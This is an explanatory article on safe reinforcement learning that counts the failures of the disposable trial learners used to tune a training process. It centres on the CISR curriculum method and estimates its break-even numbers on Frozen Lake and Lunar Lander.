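# The safety cost of training many disposable agents to design one safe training process

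## Safe learning and the trial runs behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it, for example, to teach robots to walk. Errors made during this process can cause harm, and the field of safe reinforcement learning looks for ways to make them rare or harmless. Some of its methods begin by training a batch of disposable agents, or trial learners. The engineers watch what goes wrong, keep the training process that worked best, and apply it to the agent they want to use, the final learner.

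### Learning to walk by falling

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) taught two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in a physics simulator. They limited each run to one robot and 83 minutes of experience, to stay close to the conditions of learning on a real machine.

The agent is the program that controls the robot. Fifty times a second it receives readings from the joints and a motion sensor in the body, and sends target positions to the twelve leg joints. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is higher when the robot accelerates towards a commanded speed of half a metre per second and then holds it, and lower when the robot tilts or jerks. A fall carries a fixed penalty. One attempt at the task is called an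 episode, and it lasts twelve seconds unless the robot falls.

At the start the policy is useless, and the agent can find a better one only by trying actions whose outcomes it does not know. This exploration causes the falls. With the best settings, the robots could walk after about 13 minutes of experience and fell about 440 times per run. Across all the runs in which a robot learned to walk, 99% of the falls happened before it could. Bohlinger and Peters point out that on a physical robot, each of those falls would require a reset and cause some wear on the hardware.

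### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

Safety after learning concerns how often the finished policy fails in use, while safety during learning concerns everything the agent does in training. A robot can therefore fall hundreds of times in training and never fall once it has learned to walk. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) aim for both kinds of safety in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*. Their example is a self-driving car. Simulation helps, but much of the training has to take place in a physical car, where a mistake can injure people.

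Researchers usually state the safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of a task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a limit on failures, where a failure is any event that the safety rule forbids. In the form that Turchetta and colleagues use, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

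$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}(s_t\in\mathcal{D})\right]\le\kappa .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes produced by the policy. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of forbidden states, such as lying on the ground, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the robot is in one of them and 0 otherwise. The first half maximizes expected reward, and the second half keeps the expected number of failures per episode at or below the limit $\kappa$. In this version a forbidden state ends the episode, so each episode has at most one failure, and the expected number of failures equals the probability of failing in an episode. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.01 allows, on average, one fall per hundred episodes.

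Other work replaces the yes-or-no failure with a graded cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, assigns costs to events such as touching a hazard or breaking a speed limit. A policy counts as safe in the suite when its average cost per episode is below 25.

Both versions constrain an average, which some researchers think is the wrong quantity to constrain. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a total hides severity. They compare two paths through a forbidden zone with similar total cost. The longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other, and they regard the longer stretch as more harmful. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, object that a limit above zero lets an agent trade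 violations for reward up to that limit. For a robot whose falls break things, they would rather minimize the number of falls. They accept that nobody can guarantee zero failures during training without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings behave.

For trial learners, it matters more that the formula's limit applies only to the final policy, with no term for the policies the agent tried before it. Turchetta and colleagues note that several algorithms for solving CMDPs break the constraint while finding a nearly acceptable policy.

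Tomilin and colleagues measured how large this difference can be. In one task, they used four safe learning algorithms to train a simulated humanoid to move forward under a speed limit. All four finished below the cost limit and would count as safe if judged only by their final costs, but three had exceeded the limit earlier in training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by an average, over the whole of training, of more than the limit itself. The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned to move.

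### Runs inside a search

An agent adjusts its own policy during training, but someone else sets its hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training process. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists typical ones: the step size (how far each update moves the network's weights), the batch size (how much experience goes into each update), and the number of layers in the network. Safe learning adds others, such as the size of the penalty for a fall.

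The choice can greatly affect safety. When Bohlinger and Peters replaced stiff joint controllers with softer ones on the Booster T1, the average number of falls per run rose from 437 to 2,567. One algorithm that Tomilin and colleagues tested has a setting for how it discounts its remaining safety budget. On a navigation task, a value of 0.95 gave an average cost of about 100, four times the limit. A value of 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2, but the agent achieved nothing. Other algorithms were much less sensitive to their settings, and three of them stayed close to the limit on that task under nearly every setting the researchers tried.

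Since nobody can work out the right values in advance, people search for them, and training acquires two levels. An inner run trains one agent from scratch with one combination of hyperparameters. An outer search compares many inner runs and keeps the combination that gave the best result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same structure as a loop within a loop, where the inner loop sets the model's parameters and the outer loop sets the hyperparameters. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, write the outer search as

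$$\lambda^{*}\in\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim\mathcal{I}}\left[c\big(A(i;\lambda)\big)\right].$$

$\lambda$ is one combination of hyperparameters, and $\Lambda$ is the set of combinations under consideration. $A$ is the learning algorithm, $i$ is a task from the collection $\mathcal{I}$, and $c$ is the quantity to minimise, which could be the negative of the agent's reward or an indicator of failure. Each evaluation of $A(i;\lambda)$ requires a complete inner run, with its own exploration and its own falls. If $c$ measures only the finished agent, then a setting that led to ten falls during training and one that led to a thousand get the same score whenever the finished agents are equally good.

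The tuning phase consists of all the inner runs that people make before they train the final learner. Eimer and colleagues calculate that trying just three values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 2,187 runs. The automated search methods they tested needed far fewer, and with a budget of ten full runs could match or beat the best result from the team's own sweeps of 125 runs per task. By contrast, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies and used nearly a million hours of processor time. Their agents learned from stored recordings, so the learning required no exploration and caused no new accidents. However, as Daneshmand and colleagues remark, whoever collected such recordings had failures of their own.

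The outer search can also adjust something larger than a number. Turchetta and colleagues tune a whole curriculum, the sequence of training conditions a learner passes through, by trying it on one student after another.

### Fifty robots that fall and one that does not

Suppose a company wants a robot to carry boxes through a warehouse. Its engineers build fifty trial robots and train each under different settings. The first ones fall hundreds of times, and the later ones fall less as the engineers learn which settings help. Together, the fifty robots fall 10,000 times. The engineers then use the resulting process to train a fifty-first robot. It never falls, in training or at work, and the company publishes its record of zero falls.

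The figure is true, but it doesn't show whether the method prevented the falls or moved them into the tuning phase, onto robots the figure doesn't cover. A count for the whole project would add the fifty to the one.

Real experiments can have similar proportions. Bohlinger and Peters compared six ways of training a policy for the G1 alone, in 19 runs. Multiplying the average falls for each setting by its number of runs gives a total of about 21,500. The two runs with the winning settings account for 886 of these. They made the runs to compare methods rather than to search for settings, and all the falls were simulated. The total can be calculated only because they published both figures for each setting.

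A project like the warehouse robot may have reduced risk or only moved it elsewhere. That depends on whether anything protects the trial learners, whether their failures do real damage, and whether the chosen process is as safe as its score suggests.

A robot can be protected physically or by software while it learns. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a real humanoid, 56 centimetres tall, from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm supported the humanoid while it explored and lifted it back into position after a failure. Daneshmand and colleagues instead gave each learner a recovery controller, a separate program that takes over when the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe. A mechanism like this, which moves a learner to a safe state when it enters a danger zone during training, is called an intervention. On three simulated robots, their intervention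 cut training falls by factors of 21, 43 and 255 compared with a standard algorithm, though on one of the three, 8.7% of rescues still ended in a fall. They note that the recovery controller must already exist. If somebody trained it by trial and error, the falls from that training should be counted too.

The damage a failure does depends mostly on where it happens. A fall in a simulator wastes some computing time. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a real four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour, and they had to design it to survive the wear that exploration causes. They printed its body and legs in plastic so that researchers could replace broken parts quickly. The components cost about 2,200 dollars, and a 500-dollar version has motors that wear out and overheat more easily. A failure on this robot means paying for repairs, but a car that explores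 on a public road could kill someone. Moving the trials into a simulator avoids both, provided that the simulator resembles the world closely enough for the results to carry over. The difference between the simulator and the world is called the simulation gap. Bohlinger and Peters describe one in their own work, where the simulated motion sensor has no noise or bias, and they expect a real sensor's errors to build up in the reward.

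The score of the winning process can mislead even when the trials were harmless. Two inner runs with identical settings can end differently if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Eimer and colleagues found that the best-looking settings can depend on which seeds the search used, and they recommend testing the winner on new ones. On two tasks in *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues found that three runs gave closely matching results, which the next seventeen contradicted. An outer search makes this worse because it keeps the best of many noisy scores, and the best score tends to be partly luck. The resulting overestimate is called selection bias. Suppose all fifty processes in the warehouse produced robots that fall in 2% of episodes, and the engineers tested each robot for fifty episodes. About eighteen of the fifty robots would not fall during testing.

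## A teacher that learns from many students

Turchetta and colleagues search for a curriculum much as the warehouse engineers search for settings, except that every learner trains behind a safeguard, including those used only to try out a curriculum. They call the method Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR, pronounced "Caesar"). They call each learner a student and the algorithm that chooses the curriculum the teacher. Trial learners are the students used to develop the curriculum, and final learners are the students that train with the finished one.

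CISR is modeled on how a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle. The parent might fit training wheels, then run alongside ready to catch the child, and later let the child ride alone with elbow and knee guards. Each safeguard prevents harm, but training wheels eventually hold the child back, so the parent has to judge when to move on. CISR automates that judgement and improves it by testing it on one student after another.

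### Interventions and the student's task

The engineers first give the teacher a library of interventions. Each intervention is a pair $\langle\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{T}_i\rangle$, where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a set of trigger states and $\mathcal{T}_i$ is a reset distribution over safe states. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher steps in and moves the student to a safe state drawn from $\mathcal{T}_i$. For a cyclist, a steep lean could be a trigger state, and the reset would put the bicycle upright again.

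While intervention $i$ is active, an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$\mathcal{P}_i(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } s\notin\mathcal{D}_i,\\ \mathcal{T}_i(s'\mid s) & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{D}_i.\end{cases}$$

Outside the trigger states, the task is the original one, with its own probabilities $\mathcal{P}$. In a trigger state the student's action has no effect, and the reset distribution determines what happens next. A rescue earns the student no reward but costs it nothing either, so a student could come to rely on rescues that will not be there later. To prevent this, Turchetta and colleagues limit the visits to trigger states as well as the failures. The student looks for the policy that solves

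$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\ \text{subject to}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}(s_t\in\mathcal{D})\right]\le\kappa_i,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}(s_t\in\mathcal{D}_i)\right]\le\tau_i .$$

The averages run over episodes with the intervention switched on, and $r_i$ is the original reward, except that rescues earn zero. As before, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of forbidden states. The teacher allows $\kappa_i$ failures and $\tau_i$ visits to trigger states per episode. The student's learning algorithm turns each limit into a penalty, which it raises whenever the student exceeds that limit.

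### Two guarantees

The team proves one result about the finished policy and another about the training that leads to it. The result about the finished policy is called eventual safety. Let $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ be the set of policies that respect the failure limit $\kappa$ in the original task, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}_i}$ the set of policies that respect both of the student's limits while intervention $i$ is on. Then

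$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pi_{\mathcal{M}_i}\subseteq\Pi_{\mathcal{M}} .$$

If the teacher's two tolerances add up to no more than the original limit, any policy that meets the student's limits with protection also meets the original limit without protection.

Suppose the original limit is one failure per hundred episodes, and the teacher tolerates 0.8 visits to trigger states and 0.2 failures per hundred. The intervention does nothing until an episode reaches its first trigger state, so removing it doesn't change what happens before then. At most 0.8% of episodes therefore reach a trigger state, and in the worst case all of them fail. The remaining episodes run as they did before and contribute at most 0.2 failures per hundred, so the total cannot exceed one. This reasoning covers any policy that meets the student's limits, but it does not ensure that a particular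 learning algorithm will find such a policy.

The result about training, called learning safety, has two conditions:

$$\mathcal{D}\subseteq\mathcal{D}_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a)=0\ \ \text{for all } s\notin\mathcal{D}_i,\ a\in\mathcal{A},\ s'\in\mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The trigger states must include every forbidden state, and they must also surround the forbidden states, so that no single action can carry the student from outside the trigger set into a forbidden state. When both conditions hold, the student never fails during training. At each step it is either outside the trigger set, where no action can cause a failure, or in a trigger state, from which the reset moves it back outside. A student that starts in a safe place therefore stays in safe places.

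This argument holds for any student policy and any order of interventions. If every intervention in the library meets the two conditions, a student that acts at random under a useless curriculum is as safe as a skilled student under the best one. The first trial learner has the same protection as the final learner. In the warehouse, all fifty robots would wear harnesses that always hold, so the tuning phase would add no falls during training.

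The protection ends when training ends. To score a curriculum, the teacher has to test the finished student, whose policy may still be unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues describe a safe way to do this, which keeps an additional intervention active during the test but makes the score somewhat too low. In their experiments, however, they tested the finished students in the original task without any intervention.

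### The search for a curriculum

To keep the search small, the team restricts the teacher to a simple rule, though a teacher could base its choices on everything it has observed about a student. Before each possible switch, the teacher measures the student's average reward per episode and average number of visits to trigger states, both under the current intervention. It subtracts the tolerance $\tau_i$ from the average number of visits to get the excess. The teacher switches to the next intervention in its sequence when the reward is above one threshold and the excess is below another.

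A teacher that may switch $K$ times is completely described by $3K+1$ numbers, one for each of its $K+1$ interventions and two thresholds for each switch. The team's searches had to set seven numbers in the experiment with $K=2$ and four in the one with $K=1$.

This is an outer search of the kind that Eimer and colleagues formalize, with a curriculum in place of a learning rate and the finished student's reward as the score. CISR uses Bayesian optimization to decide what to try next. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for any untried set of numbers $x$ the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The algorithm, GP-UCB, then tries the $x$ with the highest value of

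$$\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the search favours uncertain options over ones that already look good. Each new student's score improves the model.

The search needed few students by the standards of machine learning. For the easier of two tasks, Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students under random curricula and then twenty more under curricula that the algorithm chose. On the harder task, students with the same curriculum scored very differently, so the team trained ten students per curriculum and averaged their scores. They tried four curricula at first and then ten more.

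### Results on ice and on the Moon

In the easier task, Frozen Lake, the student crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal without entering a lake. The ice is slippery, and one move in five goes sideways. The library has three interventions. Two are soft resets, which return the student to where it stood one step earlier. One acts when the student is one square from a lake, and the other at two squares. The third is a hard reset, which acts at one square and sends the student back to the start.

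In the harder task, Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a flat pad. The ground around the pad is rugged and changes every episode, and the craft can sense its position but not its height above the ground. Both interventions, Narrow and Wide, put an invisible funnel around the pad. Narrow's steep walls keep the craft close to the pad, while Wide leaves it more room. If the craft touches the funnel, or comes down over the pad too fast or too tilted for its height, the teacher moves it to a safe position, levels it and stops it.

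Turchetta and colleagues ran each search three times and trained ten new students with each resulting curriculum. They compared these students with students that had a single intervention throughout and with students that had no protection. The averages were as follows.

| Task | Training method | Success after training | Training failures per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Optimized curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
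| | Soft reset at one square | 85.0% | 0 |
| | Soft reset at two squares | 82.7% | 0 |
| | Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| | Teacher that learns on one student | 57.4% | 0 |
| | No protection | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |
| Lunar Lander | Optimized curriculum | 89.2% | 1.7 |
| | Wide | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| | Narrow | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| | No protection | 88.5% | 1,251.0 |

An unprotected student on the ice failed about once every 36 steps. The optimized curriculum eliminated these failures and also produced better students. It began with a soft reset, which let students discover the goal, and later switched to the hard reset. With soft resets alone, students' progress levelled off because they could recover from mistakes that would end an episode on the real lake. Students given only hard resets went back to the start so often that they never reached the goal. In Lunar Lander, the best curriculum likewise began with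 Narrow, the intervention that made learning fast, and then switched to Wide, which is closer to the real task.

The table also shows that the interventions made training safe, while the search with trial learners improved performance. On Frozen Lake, every method with interventions had zero training failures, whatever the curriculum, but the search raised success from 85% with the best single intervention to 96%. In Lunar Lander, students that trained under Narrow alone failed less often than those with the optimized curriculum, as one would expect, since the search gave no weight to failures in training.

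Safe training did not make the landers safe afterward. In one evaluation, students from the optimized curriculum failed in 10.5% of their episodes after training, compared with 7.9% for unprotected students. Eventual safety applies to students that have learned to stay within their limits, but a student may run out of training time first or settle on a policy that slightly exceeds them.

The team also gave the Lunar Lander curriculum to students unlike those in the search. One group had noisy sensors, with a typical position error of 2.5% of the pad's width, and trained for a third longer. These students succeeded in 83.4% of episodes after 2.6 training failures each, while unprotected students with the same sensors succeeded in 86.0% after about 1,696. Another group had smaller neural networks, with one hidden layer instead of two. They succeeded in 92.1% of episodes after 1.9 failures each,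 compared with 94.5% after 1,175 for unprotected students with the same networks. The curriculum lowered both groups' success rates by two or three percentage points but prevented nearly all of the training failures. It also beat either intervention alone, by about five points for the noisy students and ten for the small networks. A curriculum found with one kind of student can therefore work for others, which is useful when only the trial learners are disposable.

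### What the interventions have to do

The method depends on a library of interventions that somebody else supplies. The teacher does not have to know the student's reward, how the environment works, or how to perform the task, just as a parent who cannot ride a bicycle can still catch a falling child. But the people who design the interventions need to know which situations are dangerous and how to get out of them. Turchetta and colleagues accept that this may take approximate knowledge of the dynamics near the danger. They argue that such safeguards exist in practice, citing the systems that keep aircraft from stalling or colliding, which they describe as close to absolutely safe.

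Frozen Lake fits the theory almost perfectly. A move covers one square, so a student always stands beside a lake before entering it, and the designers know where every lake is. Lunar Lander fits less well because its triggers are rules of thumb about position, speed and tilt, which can miss a state from which the next step is a crash. These gaps cause the 1.7 failures per student. That is still a reduction by a factor of more than 700, but it means each additional trial learner in the tuning phase adds one or two training failures, while with perfect interventions it would add none.

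Rescues must also be physically possible. A few lines of code can stop a simulated spacecraft in mid-air and level it, but a real one would need a machine to catch it. Some real safeguards work only in a laboratory, such as the motion-capture equipment Turchetta and colleagues mention, which can track a robot precisely enough to prevent collisions. In the noisy-sensor experiment, they similarly assumed that the teacher could use exact positions to rescue students that saw only blurred ones. CISR is designed for safeguards like these, because if an intervention could stay on after training, the engineers could build it into the agent.

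The theory also treats safety as all or nothing. Toonen and Simão (2025) object in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* that CISR counts a state as unsafe only if the agent cannot recover from it, and that many real tasks allow some small costs. The objection is slightly too strong, because the designers of a CISR task can put any states in the forbidden set, but it is right about graded costs. A forbidden state ends the episode, so the method has no natural way to express a rule that a robot may cross rough ground briefly but should not stay there.

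### Teachers with only one student

Earlier curriculum methods also had teachers, but each teacher learned and taught within a single training run. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, built one that chooses among subtasks of different difficulty. It keeps a running estimate $Q(a)$ of how fast the student's score on subtask $a$ is changing, and updates it after each round of practice:

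$$Q_{t+1}(a)=\alpha r_t+(1-\alpha)Q_t(a).$$

Here $r_t$ is the change in the student's score since it last practised that subtask, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the teacher discounts old results. The teacher favours subtasks on which the score is changing fastest in either direction, since a falling score means the student is forgetting. In the video game Minecraft, a student that trained only on the hardest maze made no progress. A student trained with the teacher learned that maze about as well as one trained with a hand-tuned curriculum.

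Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used a similar teacher for networks that learn to predict sequences, and in some cases it halved the training time. Neither team was concerned with safety. Matiisen and colleagues wanted to train only one student, so they gave the teacher a fixed rule of thumb. They explain that a teacher could in principle learn its strategy by reinforcement learning, but it would need many episodes, each of which is a student's entire training.

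CISR uses the additional students to learn a better strategy. On Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues tested a teacher designed by Matiisen and colleagues, which chose among the same three interventions. Its students were equally safe in training but succeeded only 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.0% for students with one soft reset and no teacher. This teacher has to try the interventions again on every new student, and each trial uses up part of that student's training. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the teacher's selection rule was designed for picking subtasks, not safeguards, but it does show that an adaptive curriculum can be worse than none when the teacher begins each time with no experience.

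Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, independently had the idea of learning from earlier students, though again without a safety constraint. Their teacher keeps a record of every student it has trained. It gives a new student some preliminary training and a set of test tasks, finds past students with similar results, and reuses the curriculum of the most successful one. They point out that CISR's students differ only in their networks' random starting weights, while their own students have different bodies. This is true of the students used in CISR's search, but the tests with noisy sensors and smaller networks show that its curriculum can also work for somewhat different students. However, CISR's teacher does not adapt its thresholds to them.

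### Whether the extra students are worth training

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) raise the most direct objection to CISR, that its teacher must be trained before it can help any student. Their alternative, Simmer, adjusts the safety limit of a single learner as it trains. They prefer Simmer for a new task about which little is known, and CISR when a teacher's strategy can carry over from another task. CISR's published experiments support only part of that second claim, because the curriculum carried over to new students but always on the task for which the search had designed it.

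Training without trial learners also leads to safety violations. Sootla and colleagues use no interventions, and they describe an initial burst of violations as inevitable for a learner that knows nothing about its environment. Their single learner commits these violations itself. They also tried several settings on their benchmark tasks before the runs they report, so their method had a tuning phase too, though a less formal one.

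The same is true of more recent work by Toonen and Simão, who criticize CISR for requiring several additional agents. They train each agent on a hand-made series of navigation tasks with more and more hazards. In one version, the agent advances at fixed times, which they chose after what they call "small experiments". In another, it advances once it has completed enough rounds of training at an acceptable cost. They measure safety by regret, the total amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit over the whole of training. With one learning algorithm, the adaptive version had the lowest regret on each of the three hardest tasks. With two others, most agents never qualified for the final task. Toonen and Simão observe that many agents advanced at about the same time, and suggest using those times to design a better fixed schedule. The teacher would again be learning from many students,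 but without interventions to protect them.

A curriculum without interventions can even make training more dangerous. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze where the curriculum places the goal. An existing method based only on reward moved the goals into the hazardous area, because they were easy to reach there, and the agent followed. The paper's method first searches for goals that the agent can reach safely, then for goals that bring high reward, and only then moves towards the real task. Among the methods that learned to solve all three test tasks safely, it had the lowest regret. But it has no guarantee about safety violations during training, and if the first goals are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find better ones.

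*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) presents a method that gradually tightens the constraints in training until they match those the agent will face in use. This makes strict constraints easier to learn. The method would not suit a task where early violations do real damage, because the looser constraints at the start allow behaviour that the final ones forbid.

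*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also uses interventions, but for one student at a time. The teacher is a second policy, and at each step an intervention function selects either the teacher's action or the student's. The function's threshold depends on how safe recent training has been, and the teacher's influence fades as the student improves. CISR has to learn from earlier students when to relax its safeguards, whereas this method adjusts them during the run. It needs an existing teacher policy but does not require a good one. While the teacher is in control, the student is therefore only as safe as the teacher's actions, without the guarantee that a complete set of trigger states would give.

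## Counting failures and compute across all the runs

The case for training CISR's additional students depends partly on whether doing so prevents more failures than it causes. These trial learners fail during the tuning phase, but each final learner then fails less often than it would have without the search. Published results rarely include every number needed for this comparison, but Turchetta and colleagues report enough for an estimate.

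### The whole-project failure count

Suppose a project trains $m$ trial learners and then $n$ final learners. Trial learner $j$ fails $a_j$ times in training and $b_j$ times in testing, and a final learner fails $f$ times on average, in training and in use. The whole-project failure count is

$$F(n)=\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j+b_j)}_{F_{\text{tune}}}+\,n f .$$

The first part, $F_{\text{tune}}$, is the price of the tuning phase. It stays the same however many final learners follow. If each learner would have failed $f_0$ times without the tuning phase, then $n$ of them would have failed $nf_0$ times. The two totals are equal at the break-even number

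$$n^{*}=\frac{F_{\text{tune}}}{f_0-f},$$

which is the number of tuning failures divided by the failures saved per final learner. A project that trains more than $n^{*}$ final learners has fewer failures than it would have had without tuning. If $f$ is no smaller than $f_0$, the tuning phase never pays for itself in failures, although it may bring other benefits.

In the warehouse example, the fifty trial robots fell 10,000 times and the final robot never fell. If a robot trained with the engineers' first settings would have fallen 500 times, the break-even number is 20 final robots. Building only one results in a net increase of 9,500 falls, while building a thousand results in a net reduction of 490,000.

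The formula also gives a rule of thumb for searches without safeguards. If trial learners fail about as often as untuned learners, and final learners hardly fail at all, then $n^{*}$ is close to $m$, so the search reduces failures only if the project trains more final learners than trial learners. To lower that threshold, the engineers have to use fewer trial learners or protect the ones they use.

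### The account for Lunar Lander

In the Lunar Lander search, the team tried fourteen curricula on ten students each, for a total of 140 students. Each student trained for fifteen stages of 100,000 steps, or 1.5 million steps, which adds up to 210 million steps across all the students.

Turchetta and colleagues do not report how often these 140 trial learners failed. The students they trained afterward averaged from 0.9 training failures each under Narrow to 3.5 under Wide. At those rates, the 140 trial learners would have failed about 126 to 490 times in total, compared with 1,251 times for one unprotected student.

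This estimate assumes that every curriculum in the search causes a number of training failures within the range for the two fixed interventions. This is plausible because each curriculum used Narrow, Wide or a switch between them, and the optimized curriculum, which switches, fell within that range. A badly timed switch might still cause more failures than either intervention alone, but the trial learners would have to average almost nine training failures each to offset the failures avoided in training a single final learner.

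That saving is 1,251 minus the 1.7 failures of a student with the optimized curriculum, or about 1,249. The break-even number of final learners is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4, so if only training failures count, the first final learner avoids more failures than the search caused. Had the same 140 trial learners trained without protection, they would have failed about 175,000 times, and the team would have needed 141 final learners to offset those failures.

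The team ran the whole search three times to check that the result was robust, which brings the total to 420 trial learners and triples the estimate. Anyone who adopted the method would need only one search.

### Crashes in the test flights

The published counts of training failures exclude any crashes in the unprotected test flights that the teacher uses to score a curriculum. Turchetta and colleagues do not state how many of these flights each trial learner made.

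If the trial learners fail in 15% of their test flights, each test flight per learner adds 140 × 0.15 = 21 failures. The 15% rate is not pessimistic, because a search has to include poor curricula as well as good ones, and in one evaluation students failed in 10.5% of flights after the optimized curriculum, 17.6% after Wide and 30.0% after Narrow. The table shows how the failures add up.

| Test flights per trial learner | Failures in the tuning phase | Break-even number of final learners |
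|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126–490 | 0.1–0.4 |
| 10 | 336–700 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 36 | 882–1,246 | 0.7–1.0 |
| 100 | 2,226–2,590 | 1.8–2.1 |
| 1,000 | 21,126–21,490 | 16.9–17.2 |

On the higher estimate of training failures, about 36 test flights per disposable agent are enough to cancel the failures avoided by training a single final learner. On the lower estimate, it takes about 53. At 100 flights per agent, the method reduces total failures only if it is used to train at least three final learners, or at least two on the lower estimate.

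The last row is plausible. To evaluate the finished curricula, the team flew each student for 200,000 steps, because shorter tests gave inaccurate results. They say a well-trained student needs 150 to 250 steps to land, so each test covered roughly a thousand flights. If they also used this test during the search, the trial learners crashed about 21,000 times in testing, at least forty times as often as in training.

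A longer test gives a more reliable score, but without protection it also causes more crashes. The team's safe form of testing, which leaves an intervention on, would avoid most of them. If protected tests caused failures at the same rate per step as protected training, a thousand flights per trial learner would add 17 to 65 failures to the whole search, instead of 21,000.

Frozen Lake has a similar gap, because its published figure of zero failures covers only training. The interventions prevent every failure in training, so the thirty trial learners had none, and each final learner avoids about 3,076. The trial learners would each have to enter the lake more than a hundred times in testing to cancel out the failures that one final learner avoids. But to draw learning curves, the team paused each student in the final comparison after each of eleven training stages and let it move without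 protection for 10,000 steps. These students took as many unprotected steps in testing as they took steps in training. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they did this only for analysis and that nobody should do it in practice.

### The choice of comparison

The figure of 1,251 failures is for a student with no protection. An engineer who already has the two interventions could instead skip the search and use one of them throughout. Compared with Narrow alone, the search never offsets its own training failures, because students under Narrow failed less often. Compared with Wide alone, it avoids 1.8 failures per final learner and offsets its own failures after 70 to 272 final learners, before counting any test flights.

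The search does better when failures in use are also counted. Learners fail on 10.5% of flights in use after the optimized curriculum and 30.0% after Narrow, so the optimized curriculum avoids almost 0.2 failures per flight. At that rate, the final learners make up for 490 tuning failures after about 2,500 combined flights. If each trial learner made a thousand test flights, the final learners would need about 110,000.

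Failures in use can also count against the curriculum. In the same evaluation, students trained without protection failed less often, in 7.9% of flights. If that difference is real, a lander trained with the curriculum fails 26 more times per thousand flights, and after about 47,000 flights these extra failures outnumber the ones it avoided in training. The difference may be noise, because the curriculum's students succeeded slightly more often than the unprotected ones on average over the three searches. But for a system that will work for years, a small difference in the final failure rate can matter more than all the failures in training.

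Measuring $f_0$ also causes failures. The ten unprotected students in the comparison group failed about 12,500 times, about 25 times the higher estimate for training all 140 trial learners. The experiments with noisy sensors and smaller networks also needed unprotected groups, bringing the total to about 41,000 failures, and repeating the evaluation for each of the three searches may have tripled it. These failures count toward the research project's total, but not toward that of a company that later uses the method. They do no harm in a simulator, but a team working with real spacecraft could not accept so many and would have to estimate $f_0$ from old records or a few short runs.

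Other runs may be missing from the account. Turchetta and colleagues list the students' own hyperparameters but don't say how they chose them. The learning rate is 0.001 for Frozen Lake and 0.005 for Lunar Lander, and the upper bound on the safety penalty is 0.5 for Frozen Lake and 120 for Lunar Lander. They raised the bound to 160 for the students with noisy sensors. Values this different suggest that someone tried alternatives first. A single preliminary student trained without interventions would have added about 1,251 failures, more than twice the higher estimate for training all 140 trial learners.

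### Weighting failures by severity

So far, every failure has counted the same. To allow for severity, let $T_k$ be the number of tuning failures of type $k$, and give each type a weight $w_k$, such as its repair cost. The break-even number becomes

$$n^{*}_{w}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,T_k}{\sum_k w_k\,(f_{0,k}-f_k)} .$$

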